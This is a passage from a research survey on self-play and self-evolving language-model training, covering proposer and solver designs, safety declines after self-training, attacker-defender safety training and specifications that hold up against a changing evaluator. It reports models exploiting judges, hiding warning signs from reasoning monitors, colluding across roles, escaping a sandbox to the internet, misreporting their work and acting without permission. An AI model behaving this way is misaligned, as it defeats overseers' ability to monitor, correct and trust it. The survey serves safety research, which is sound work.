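The remedy was a third role, the *Guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that rates the proposer's problems. Its score is

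relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4 and redundancy from 0 to 1. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. A relevant lemma with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while an equally relevant tangle of unrelated claims scores 0. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the basic reward.

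With the Guide, the problems kept roughly the length and form of the target theorems. This is weak evidence of quality, because the rubric penalises departures in length and form. The number of target theorems proved is a better measure. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that training would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of them with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This difference is modest given that the fits varied by about 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the small model had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per theorem.

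These percentages count a theorem as proved if the solver has ever proved it, so they cannot fall when the solver forgets a proof. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report the share of theorems proved in each round's eight attempts, which rose steadily. This rise is evidence against widespread forgetting, but the solver could still have forgotten particular proofs.

Freezing the proposer avoided the artificial statements but gave worse results than training it without a Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen proposer wrote, which supports the usual argument for a moving evaluator. Yet the Guide is fixed, and the researchers wrote its rubric after inspecting faulty problems from a long test run. They expect harder theorems to require a Guide that learns too. If the Guide learns, its standards could drift along with the proposer's.

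A different training method for the solver led to something much closer to disengagement. The solver's answers became so uniform that it proved most problems either every time or never. The proposer got no reward for either kind, so it stopped learning, and the final estimate was essentially the same as without any self-written problems. Replacing the solver's training method fixed this, but improving the proposer's reward would not have helped.

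Outside mathematics and code, a language model often has to act as the verifier as well. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and every model improved with one. On the length comparisons, GPT-4o-Mini's accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.66. But a solver trained with a judge that is still wrong in a third of such cases has many errors to exploit.

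### Repetition that looks like variety

Several designs penalise a proposer for writing similar questions, because a batch of near-copies would teach the solver little. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and gives each question a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. If all 100 questions in a batch differ, each gets a penalty of 1/100. If the next batch repeats the same 100 questions, each gets the same penalty, because the penalty does not depend on earlier batches.

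Li and colleagues call the result a *diversity illusion*. They asked GPT-4o whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to similar earlier ones, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71 to 84 per cent during training, while the penalty for repetition within a batch fell. A 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9 after five. An 8-billion-parameter model's score also declined but stayed well above its starting level.

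The illusion can also arise within a batch. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs between them, and another how many motorcycles and cars make up 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. Despite the different wording, both lead to x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, with the answer 23 and 12, so the solver practises the same method twice.

R-Diverse translates each question into a short program and compares the programs, which removes surface details such as chickens and cars. It also stores earlier questions in a memory and penalises new ones that resemble them. About 30 per cent of the solver's training data comes from this memory, so that the solver keeps its old skills. The memory is therefore an archive with two opposite uses, since it pushes the proposer away from old questions while making the solver keep practising them. The smaller model's mathematics score rose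 in all five iterations, reaching 52.6. Removing the memory penalty and everything that depends on it lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing only the practice on old questions lowered it by 1.4.

Li and colleagues also tested solvers from each stage on questions from every stage, much as in the master tournaments used with robots. Each set had 200 questions, with reference answers from GPT-4o.

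| Questions from iteration | Pass rate of the solver they targeted | Pass rate of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 39.0% |

The solvers' pass rate on current questions hardly changed because the questions became harder as the solvers improved. On the first set of questions, the final solver reached 60.5 per cent. A limit on the current pass rate would therefore not have alerted an operator who wanted to stop training when the model became too capable.

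The researchers describe R-Zero's repetition as cycling, and the proposer does return to old questions. But a high share of duplicates could also mean that the proposer kept asking the same questions without moving on to others, which would not be cycling.

### Measuring what remains to be learned

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when it produces more data without more for the model to learn. Their definition starts from the shortest description of some data X that a learner with limited size and computing time can find. This minimises

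|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model P that describes the patterns, and the second term is what remains unpredictable. The length of the best model measures the *learnable information*. A long row of zeros has very little, because the pattern is trivial. Random coin tosses also have very little, because there is no pattern.

In practice, they estimate it by adding up how much training reduces the surprisal of each piece of text. If a word initially has a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, so the word adds 2 bits to the estimate. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit both before and after training, so it adds nothing.

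In small experiments based on Absolute Zero's coding tasks, learnable information fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds instead of growing. Liu and colleagues connect this to a decline in the solver and a collapse in the variety of problems. They also cite reports that Absolute Zero's proposer tended towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged. A gate that only checks execution would admit these programs because they are valid and have definite outputs. Liu and colleagues propose letting the verifier improve with the solver, increasing the model's capacity and bringing in outside information, but theirs is a position paper and its experiments do not test that combination. They also concede that learnable information need not be useful for any particular task.

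Wang and colleagues use a related name for a simpler measurement. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then calculate

Cₜ = average surprise at round t's data − average surprise at round t − 1's data,

both under the small model fitted to round t − 1. A value near zero suggests that the new round resembles the previous one. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, Cₜ reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. Across six methods, the measure fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, less than a point below the best checkpoint.

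This is useful evidence that an operator can detect saturation without a set of correct answers. But Cₜ measures novelty more than learning. A round of random text would be hard for the small model to predict and so produce a high value, though it would count for little under Liu and colleagues' definition. True cycling could also go undetected. If a proposer alternated between algebra and geometry, each round would look new compared with the previous one, even though the run was making no progress. R-Zero's value near zero suggests that its proposer produced similar questions from round to round, which is another reason to treat "cycling" as a loose label for its failure.

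The same run provides the clearest evidence of lost abilities. Wang and colleagues gave the solver eight attempts at each of 500 problems it had not trained on. It solved 75.4 per cent at least once in round 4 but 55.6 per cent in round 15. The average number of different correct methods per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The closest older term for this is forgetting, but the cause differs. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to repeated training on the model's own most common answers, which could happen even if the questions stayed the same.

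### Loss of ability and harm

All these experiments judge success mainly by performance in areas such as mathematics and coding. A solver that predicts almost no program outputs correctly is useless for that task, but that does not show it is dangerous. A run that avoids collapse produces a more capable model, which might do more damage if its behaviour were harmful. The gated Python runs and the steady gains of R-Diverse are therefore evidence about reliable training, and an operator would need separate tests to assess safety.

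A few remarks in this literature concern safety. Zhao and colleagues noticed occasional worrying passages in a Llama model's written reasoning during self-play and called for safety-aware training. Yu and colleagues list trustworthiness as an unsolved problem and warn that self-play may amplify biases. Neither remark shows how often self-play changes a model's tendency to cause harm.

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* tests programs for validity but not safety. It admits any program that finishes and prints the same output on two runs, so a program that deleted a user's files and then printed "done" could pass. Pu and colleagues separately ran programs in a sandbox with a ten-second limit. Neither the solver's accuracy nor the proposer's reward would show whether a program had tried to touch files outside the sandbox.

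## Safety measurements in self-training and in attacker-defender training

Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. If a developer then lets a model train itself on programming problems, as Absolute Zero does, the score counts only correct answers, so the model could stop refusing without lowering its score. Researchers have checked for this by measuring safety before and after such training. Other work trains for safety directly, by having one model write attacks and rewarding another for resisting them.

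### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and produces undesirable or harmful behaviour. They compared four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. Their tests included HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. In both, a separate model judges whether each reply is safe. They also used RedCode-Gen, which measures how many of 160 requests for malicious code the model clearly refuses.

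| Starting model | HarmBench, safe replies | SALAD-Bench, safe replies | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so the smallest fall on it could be due to chance in which requests were chosen. The falls on SALAD-Bench are too large for that. Refusals changed the most, with the smaller coding model going from 50 refusals in 160 to one. Better programming skill cannot explain this result, because even useless code counts as a failure to refuse.

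SEAgent learns to operate a computer from tasks that a second model sets at increasing difficulty. With training, the share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Greater skill is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because the agent's success on ordinary tasks also rose, in one word processor from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent, and an agent that can barely use the software cannot do much harm with it. However, Shao and colleagues describe requests that the agent refused before training and carried out afterwards, and it lost its earlier tendency to avoid phishing sites.

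The timing of the decline affects how long a safety test remains informative. In a 200-step run of Absolute Zero, tested every ten steps, the share of safe replies fell gradually. By contrast, a customer-service agent that stored past conversations and their ratings remained stable for 50 rounds, then deteriorated sharply by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Five consecutive checks would have given no warning, but each used only ten queries, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

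Extra safety training afterwards reversed only part of the decline. With 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, the smaller general model's HarmBench figure rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original 64.0.

### Is the moving evaluator to blame?

These declines followed self-training, but a changing set of problems may not have caused them. Shao and colleagues tested one alternative explanation with the 7-billion-parameter coding model. They collected the problems it had solved correctly during self-play and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the copy was trained without a changing reward or a proposer that responded to it.

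On HarmBench, the starting model gave 282 safe replies out of 400, the self-play model 254, and the imitation-trained copy 209. The copy's decline shows that safety can fall without a moving evaluator. Shao and colleagues connect the result with earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety, perhaps because safety training changes a model only superficially.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the proposer, because imitation may change a model more than reinforcement learning does, and the imitated problems came from self-play. A cleaner experiment would train another copy by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems for the same number of steps. If its safety fell as far as the self-play model's, the moving evaluator would have caused no additional decline.

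In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used an evaluator that was fixed from the start. AFlow, a program that redesigns how an agent divides up its work, searched for designs that performed better on a fixed set of coding problems. After 20 rounds, the refusal rate for requests for malicious code had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the model's weights never changed. The winning design made three separate attempts and selected one, and the researchers found that the selection step could choose a more detailed and more harmful answer.

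A rough calculation shows how much this step alone could lower the refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the selector always preferred code to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which would happen 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Attempts by the same model are not independent, so the close match with 5.6 per cent may be partly luck. Still, a system can become much less safe without any change in the model's tendency to refuse.

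Memory alone can also have a large effect. After an agent built on a 480-billion-parameter coding model stored strategies from earlier programming tasks, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Telling it to treat the memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9 per cent. Any of these changes can therefore invalidate an earlier safety test, even if the evaluator stays the same.

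### Matching each agent with one that does not evolve

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each self-evolving agent with one that never updates. Comparing an agent before and after training cannot show which failures an update caused, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Both agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to files such as emails, calendars, and health and financial records. The evolving agent can rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools, but its model weights stay fixed.

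Each of the 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks that encourage updates, followed by five safety tests with updating switched off. For example, an agent might learn to combine a person's insurance, medical and contact details to prepare for an appointment. A later request from an employer would test whether the agent still withholds what it should. The agent receives feedback on whether it completed its tasks but never on safety.

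Across three models and 720 safety tests, the evolving agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks and their partners 35.7 per cent, but the evolving agents committed all 316 safety failures. Tool updates were the most dangerous, with failures in 56 per cent of tests. In one case, an agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked to.

The zero is much less impressive than it looks, because it largely results from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that the non-evolving agent had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the evolving agent would fail. Suppose two identical agents each failed any version at random a quarter of the time. On each version, the chance that the first failed and the second passed would be 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 per cent. Over six versions, the search would find at least one such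 case about 71 per cent of the time.

Chance explains less than this in the real experiment, because paired agents often failed the same versions and a judge model also had to trace each failure to an earlier update. The results for all versions tried give a fairer comparison. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 per cent, and their partners failed 833, or 24 per cent. Only the evolving agent failed in 514 pairs, and only its partner failed in 242.

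That difference of eight percentage points is evidence that self-evolution made failures more common in these tests, but it may overstate the effect because the search favoured versions that made the evolving agent look worse. Das and colleagues also caution that they can use the pairing to attribute failures only to the updates as a whole, because no comparison agent differs by only one update. As with AFlow, the agents had no evolving opponent or judge, so the experiment shows a risk of persistent updates but does not test the effect of a moving evaluator.

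### Making safety the contest

Attacker-defender training adds the missing incentive to stay safe but also makes the measure of safety depend on an opponent that is learning. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two separate language models in a system called AdvGame. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the original. A third model, which does not learn during training, acts as the judge.

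| Original request | Defender earns reward for | Attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steering the user to safe, related information | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Giving a direct and helpful answer | Getting the defender to hold back |

Without the harmless requests, a defender could win easily by refusing everything. AdvGame rewards the attacker for making harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. If the attacker's reward were simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad answer to either kind of request.

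Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use one model for both roles. Their method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), starts from 5,000 harmful goals. The model writes an attack for a goal and then responds to its own attack, and a fixed outside judge gives the response a score from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The rewards are

attack reward = (score − 1)/4 and defence reward = (5 − score)/4.

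A score of 2 gives the attack a reward of 0.25 and the defence a reward of 0.75. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum. This defence reward includes no separate credit for helping with harmless requests.

SSP also stores attacks that the defender handled badly and replays them later, prioritizing those with low rewards or few past replays. Once the defender handles a stored attack well enough, SSP deletes it. This keeps practice focused on current weaknesses, but the defender could forget how to handle a deleted attack unless the attacker happens to produce it again.

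In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with six kinds of attack, SSP reduced attack success rates from 39–95 per cent to 1–3 per cent. The closest competing method, ACE-Safety, reduced them to 2–5 per cent. But on Vicuna-7B, an older model, ACE-Safety did slightly better than SSP against three of the six attacks.

AdvGame's experiments make it easier to tell which part of the design helps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against versions of Qwen2.5-7B on three fixed tests. Self-RedTeam, an earlier system, uses one model for both roles and gives the roles opposite rewards, as SSP does.

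| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, using the version closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

In this experiment, training the attacker to find better attacks helped on all three tests. But the defender achieved between 82 and 99 per cent of the total reduction when trained against an attacker that had learned only to produce rewrites in the right format.

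In theory, the attacker might matter less than one would expect, because an ideal defender would give the best available answer to every possible prompt and would need no adjustment when the attacker changed. Paulus and colleagues use nearly this property to derive the equilibrium of their game. The property is only approximate in practice, because the defender has to infer from the rewritten prompt whether the original request was harmful. Real training also covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, and a better attacker can direct training towards the ones that cause trouble.

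### An attacker that stops attacking

Paulus and colleagues warn that using one model as both attacker and defender can lead to a degenerate solution in which the attacker refuses to create harmful attacks. Defence training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, and a request to write an attack is itself harmful. If the model learns to refuse as the attacker too, the defender faces nothing dangerous and gets a perfect score, which is a form of collusion.

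The overall objective that Wang and colleagues write down for SSP shows how the incentive can arise. It adds the defence reward to the attack reward multiplied by a weight λ. Since the two rewards sum to 1, the total for one exchange is

λ × attack reward + defence reward = λ + (1 − λ) × defence reward.

With λ = 0.5, a completely successful attack gives a total of 0.5 and a completely failed one gives 1, so a model that maximised the total would do best by writing attacks that fail. With λ = 1, the total would be 1 regardless of the attack's outcome. Training methods can avoid this by rewarding each piece of text only for its own role, but the two roles share weights, so training in one can affect the other.

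Separate models remove that route but do not guarantee that the attacker will attack. An ordinary version of Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker. AdvGame discards a pair of attempts if neither keeps the meaning of the original request. If a refusal counts as a failure to keep the meaning, an attacker that always refused would receive no signal to start attacking again. In that respect it would resemble a disengaged population more than a colluding one.

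Paulus and colleagues have another objection to sharing weights between the attacker and defender. They consider a model unsafe to release as a defender if it can write effective attacks when given the right instructions. Their own method produces a separate attacker that also works against other models, and they recommend keeping it in controlled settings. A safety rule for such a run would have to cover both models, although only the defender is meant for the public.

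### What a falling attack rate means

Suppose attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time at the start of training and 10 per cent at the end. The defender may have improved, or the attacker may have got worse. The two constructed runs below have the same training record.

| Match | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker against first defender | 40% | 40% |
| Final attacker against final defender | 10% | 10% |
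| First attacker against final defender | 40% | 5% |
| Final attacker against first defender | 10% | 60% |

In run 1, the defender has learned nothing and the attacker has almost stopped attacking. In run 2, both have improved. Both defenders would pass a safety rule that required an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent, and only matches between attackers and defenders from different stages of training show the difference.

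AdvGame's published results include one such match. The final attacker made ten attempts at each harmful request. It succeeded at least once on 55.6 per cent of the requests against the original Qwen model and on 11.3 per cent against the final defender. Since the attacker was still effective against the original model, the low rate against the defender reflects real resistance.

Opponents from one run still cover only what that run explored. Paulus and colleagues therefore also tested the finished defender with automated methods that develop new attacks against it. Two methods that use ordinary language succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 45.0 and 48.8 per cent against the original model. A third, which can use text that no person would write, still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time. AdvGame's attacker had produced only readable attacks during training, because a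 penalty kept its output close to normal language.

The Llama version had a larger gap. AdvGame reduced the success rate of attacks from the DAN collection only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent, while three other defence methods reduced it to 1 per cent or less on a closely related model. AdvGame reduced the rate on HarmBench to 7.4 per cent, so an operator who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the weakness to DAN attacks.

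A low attack success rate can also come from excessive caution. LifelongSA, one of those three methods, let through 0.1 per cent of the harmful WildJailbreak attacks, but it complied with only 11.2 per cent of harmless requests written in a similar style. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with 69.9 per cent of those harmless requests, down from 98.8 per cent before training. A specification that only limited attack success would favour LifelongSA, so a usable one also needs a minimum rate of compliance with harmless requests.

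An operator also cannot easily apply a threshold from one study to another. Against Qwen2.5-7B without extra defences, an attack method with the same name succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time in the AdvGame tests and 80.4 per cent in the SSP tests. The two studies may have used different requests, judges or settings. A rule such as "no more than 5 per cent" means little unless it specifies all of these.

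### The case for updating the judge

The attack success rate depends on three things, and a training process can change each of them:

attack rateₜ = the average of Jₜ(x, Dₜ(x)) over prompts x from attacker Aₜ.

Here Dₜ(x) is the defender's answer at time t, and Jₜ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. AdvGame and SSP both train A and D but not J. Keeping the judge fixed seems safer, since the same answer to the same prompt then gets the same verdict throughout the run, apart from noise.

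But a fixed judge can become less reliable as training proceeds. Its designers tested it on the kinds of answers models gave before training, and training rewards any answer that gets a good verdict, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. The more the defender learns, the more its answers may differ from the ones used to test the judge. Researchers replace fixed opponents with learning ones for the same reason.

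AdvGame provides some evidence that a fixed judge can mislead in this way. In the main version, the judge picks the better of two replies. When it scored each reply separately instead, training rewards looked better for both attacker and defender, yet the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models exploited the separate scores. They point out that the two reward curves came from different judging methods, so the apparent improvement may have been partly a difference of scale. Neither judge learned during the run, and the remedy in this case was to have a fixed judge compare replies, which is easier than scoring each one separately.

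A developer can also train the judge alongside the defender, and Paulus and colleagues mention an earlier system that does this as a collaborative game. Whether updating the judge helps depends on where its corrections come from. Suppose a defender gives 100 harmful answers, 80 blatant and 20 disguised as fiction or technical discussion, and the judge catches only the blatant ones. Training against this judge removes those 80 and brings the measured rate of harm to zero, but it leaves the other 20 and may encourage more like them.

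If people label a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed, they will find some of the disguised answers, and the judge can learn to catch them. But if the judge learns only from its own earlier verdicts, those answers enter its training data as safe examples. The defender and the judge then agree more and more, while the fault that neither can detect remains. Training would settle into a mediocre stable state, where the defender gets a perfect safety score despite that fault.

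The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, discussed earlier, allows for either less exploitation or shared blind spots. The difference between fresh labels and reused verdicts is one plausible explanation for why updating could help one system and harm another, but none of the experiments above compares the two directly.

SEABench includes a checker that read the written reasoning of agents built on Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that followed changes to tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is faulty. The checker played no part in the agents' learning, so they had never been rewarded for satisfying it. Adding its verdict to the training score could teach them to leave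 the warning signs out of their reasoning, as happened with the reasoning monitor for cheating described earlier.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that every component of a self-modifying agent can change, including the code that verifies its behaviour, so there may be no checker outside the process. The agent could then pass a check because its behaviour improved or because an update weakened the check, and the record of passes would be the same either way.

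## Proposals for specifications that survive a changing evaluator

If an agent can rewrite the code that checks it, passing the check proves little. A threshold on a training score has a similar weakness, because the opponents or judges behind the score keep changing. A more durable specification has to refer to something that training leaves alone. The evolving network attacks and defences from earlier can illustrate five forms it could take:

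- **A fixed outside test.** A finished defence must stop at least 95 of 100 attacks that outside testers wrote and that training never used.
- **A prohibition.** No candidate may send traffic outside the simulation at any time.
- **An archive.** A new defence must stop every stored attack that an earlier accepted defence stopped.
- **A bound on exploitability.** An attacker newly trained against a frozen copy of the defence must succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts.
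- **Conditions on the run.** Only attack programs that testers have checked may enter training, and the run stops if every defence gets the same score for ten rounds.

### Tests that training never sees

A fixed test measures the same thing throughout a run. If a defence in round 50 stops 97 of the test's 100 attacks and its descendant in round 500 stops 80, the descendant is worse at stopping those attacks, even if it has a perfect score against its current attackers. The test would therefore reveal whether a population had drifted after disengagement or settled into a mediocre stable state.

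Comparing successive versions of a model can affect release decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The report does not attribute the decline to a changing evaluator, but it shows that a newer model can be less safe than its predecessor and that comparing the two can reveal this.

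Keeping a test's attacks out of the training data does not fully separate the test from training, because an operator who tries many defences is more likely to find one that passes by luck. Suppose the test has 100 attacks and a defence must stop at least 95 to pass. A defence that really stops 90 per cent of such attacks has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. If the operator tests 20 such defences and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 69 per cent. A second test with new attacks, used once on the chosen defence, would bring the chance of passing back down to about 6 per cent.

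A language model may also recognise that it is taking a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have affected these results. For example, if a model recognised 90 per cent of the test cases and behaved well in all of them, but misbehaved in 5 per cent of the rest, the test would show a rate of 0.5 per cent. The rate in ordinary use could be 5 per cent.

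Fixed tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. New tests improve coverage, but a score of 95 on the revised set is not equivalent to a 95 on the old one. An operator who wants to compare models over time has to keep the old questions and report their results separately.

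### Prohibitions that mention no score

A prohibition has no pass mark, so it does not need recalibrating when opponents change. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company should train frontier models without live internet access. A model that reaches a public website has broken this rule regardless of its training score, opponents or graders. To enforce it, OpenAI uses restricted sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

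Enforcement can fail even when the rule is clear. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and got limited internet access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

A physical or software barrier is safer than a penalty. If each attempt to reach the internet lowers the training score, a candidate can raise its score by hiding its attempts. The models that learned to leave cheating out of their written reasoning did something similar. The candidate must also be unable to alter the barrier. Lin and colleagues point out that defenders can rely on an ordinary agent's weights and tools staying fixed after release, but not on a self-evolving agent's.

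Prohibitions also miss harms that nobody foresaw, such as the box-riding in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. An *allow-list* partly solves this by naming the permitted actions instead of the forbidden ones. A network defence that may only inspect and block traffic cannot delete files, contact outside computers or do many other things that nobody thought to forbid.

However, a defence that blocked every customer would still comply, because blocking is on the list. The operator would also need a rule about effects, which is harder to check.

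### Archives in which every test still counts

A strict archive protects directly against forgetting. Unlike the hall of fame, it rejects any new defence that fails against even one stored attack. Its guarantee is also stronger than IPCA's, because it applies to the one candidate that an operator installs and not just to the archive as a whole.

If chance affects the results, the rule becomes harder to satisfy as the archive grows, even for a good candidate. A defence that stops each stored attack 99.9 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of stopping all of 200 different attacks, each tried once. With 5,000 attacks, the chance is 0.7 per cent. The operator can allow some failures, but then has to decide how many and for which attacks.

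Pruning would keep the safety archive small but conflict with its purpose. For language models that train by self-play, Yu and colleagues propose keeping a pool of valuable past examples to prevent forgetting, and retiring examples that the model has fully mastered, since further practice on them wastes computing. Retiring them makes sense for learning, but an operator needs to keep the safety tests that a model has mastered. An operator could keep a changing pool for practice and a separate list of acceptance tests from which nothing is ever removed.

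The separate list would also help with another weakness. If the stored tests appear in training, a pass may only show that the candidate has practised those cases. Even a perfect record against past tests does not show that the candidate can handle new ones. KataGo's final defender could typically beat its past adversaries but, with little search, lost most of its games to a newly trained one.

### A newly trained adversary

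That result is the main argument for testing a frozen candidate against an adversary with a separate history. The adversary gains nothing from sparing the candidate, and its attacks do not depend on which ones happened to survive in the candidate's training run.

Searching for attackers gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the limit is a 1 per cent success rate and the best attacker found succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, the candidate passes, but an undiscovered attacker might succeed every time. A usable rule therefore has to state the attacker's computing budget, training method and level of access to the candidate. As attack methods improve, an old budget becomes less informative, so this form of specification can also go out of date.

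OpenAI uses a related method to test its barriers. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents they should not be able to contact. The attackers therefore improve along with the models that the barriers must contain. But prompting an existing model to attack is a weaker test than training one to attack, and the test would give false reassurance if the model refused or made little effort.

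A candidate can also be harmful even if it is impossible to exploit, as the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors showed. Similarly, a defence that blocks all traffic gives attackers no way in but also shuts out legitimate users. An operator could reward the adversary for causing harm instead of winning, so that the bound applies to the worst harm found. This requires a definition of harm from outside the game, and it still misses damage the candidate does unprovoked.

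### Conditions on the run

Rules of this kind, such as the strict gate that prevented collapse in the Python experiments, govern what enters training and when training has to stop. Yu and colleagues suggest two further controls for self-play. Each piece of data would carry a verifiable record of its origin, and if a suspicious pattern appeared, the system would block the source and return the model to an earlier saved version. The system would also rescore random samples with the evaluator and withhold a batch if the new scores differed too much from the old ones.

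Rescoring can expose tampering, but it works less well when the evaluator learns. If the model and the evaluator share a blind spot, the two sets of scores agree and the faulty batch enters training. The system may also withhold good data because the scores differ after developers correct the evaluator. Scoring the same samples with a frozen copy of the original evaluator would show how much the current one's scoring had changed, but not which evaluator was right.

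Stopping rules limit the damage from faults that get past these controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one OpenAI adopted for its more capable models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 reports that a newer control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each research task to shut itself down. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from noticing and judging the problem.

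A stopping rule can even use the training score, provided the rule means the same thing whoever the opponents are. For example, equal scores for every defence suggest disengagement, whichever attackers produced them. Stopping the run when this happens avoids the calibration problem that comes with accepting a high score as evidence of safety.

Conditions fail when developers implement them incorrectly. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training in which OpenAI accidentally exposed models' step-by-step reasoning to its automated graders, which could teach models to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but the mistake shows why operators need records of whether each condition held. Even a run that met every condition could produce a harmful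 system, so the system still needs testing.

### Comparing the five forms

The table shows how each form would deal with a safety problem arising from one of the familiar failures. The entries are inferences from the experiments and proofs above, since no study has compared all five forms.

| Specification | Cycling | Forgetting | Disengagement | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside test | Detects unsafe phases if repeated often enough | Detects loss of the abilities it covers | Detects decline behind a constant score | Detects poor performance behind a good score |
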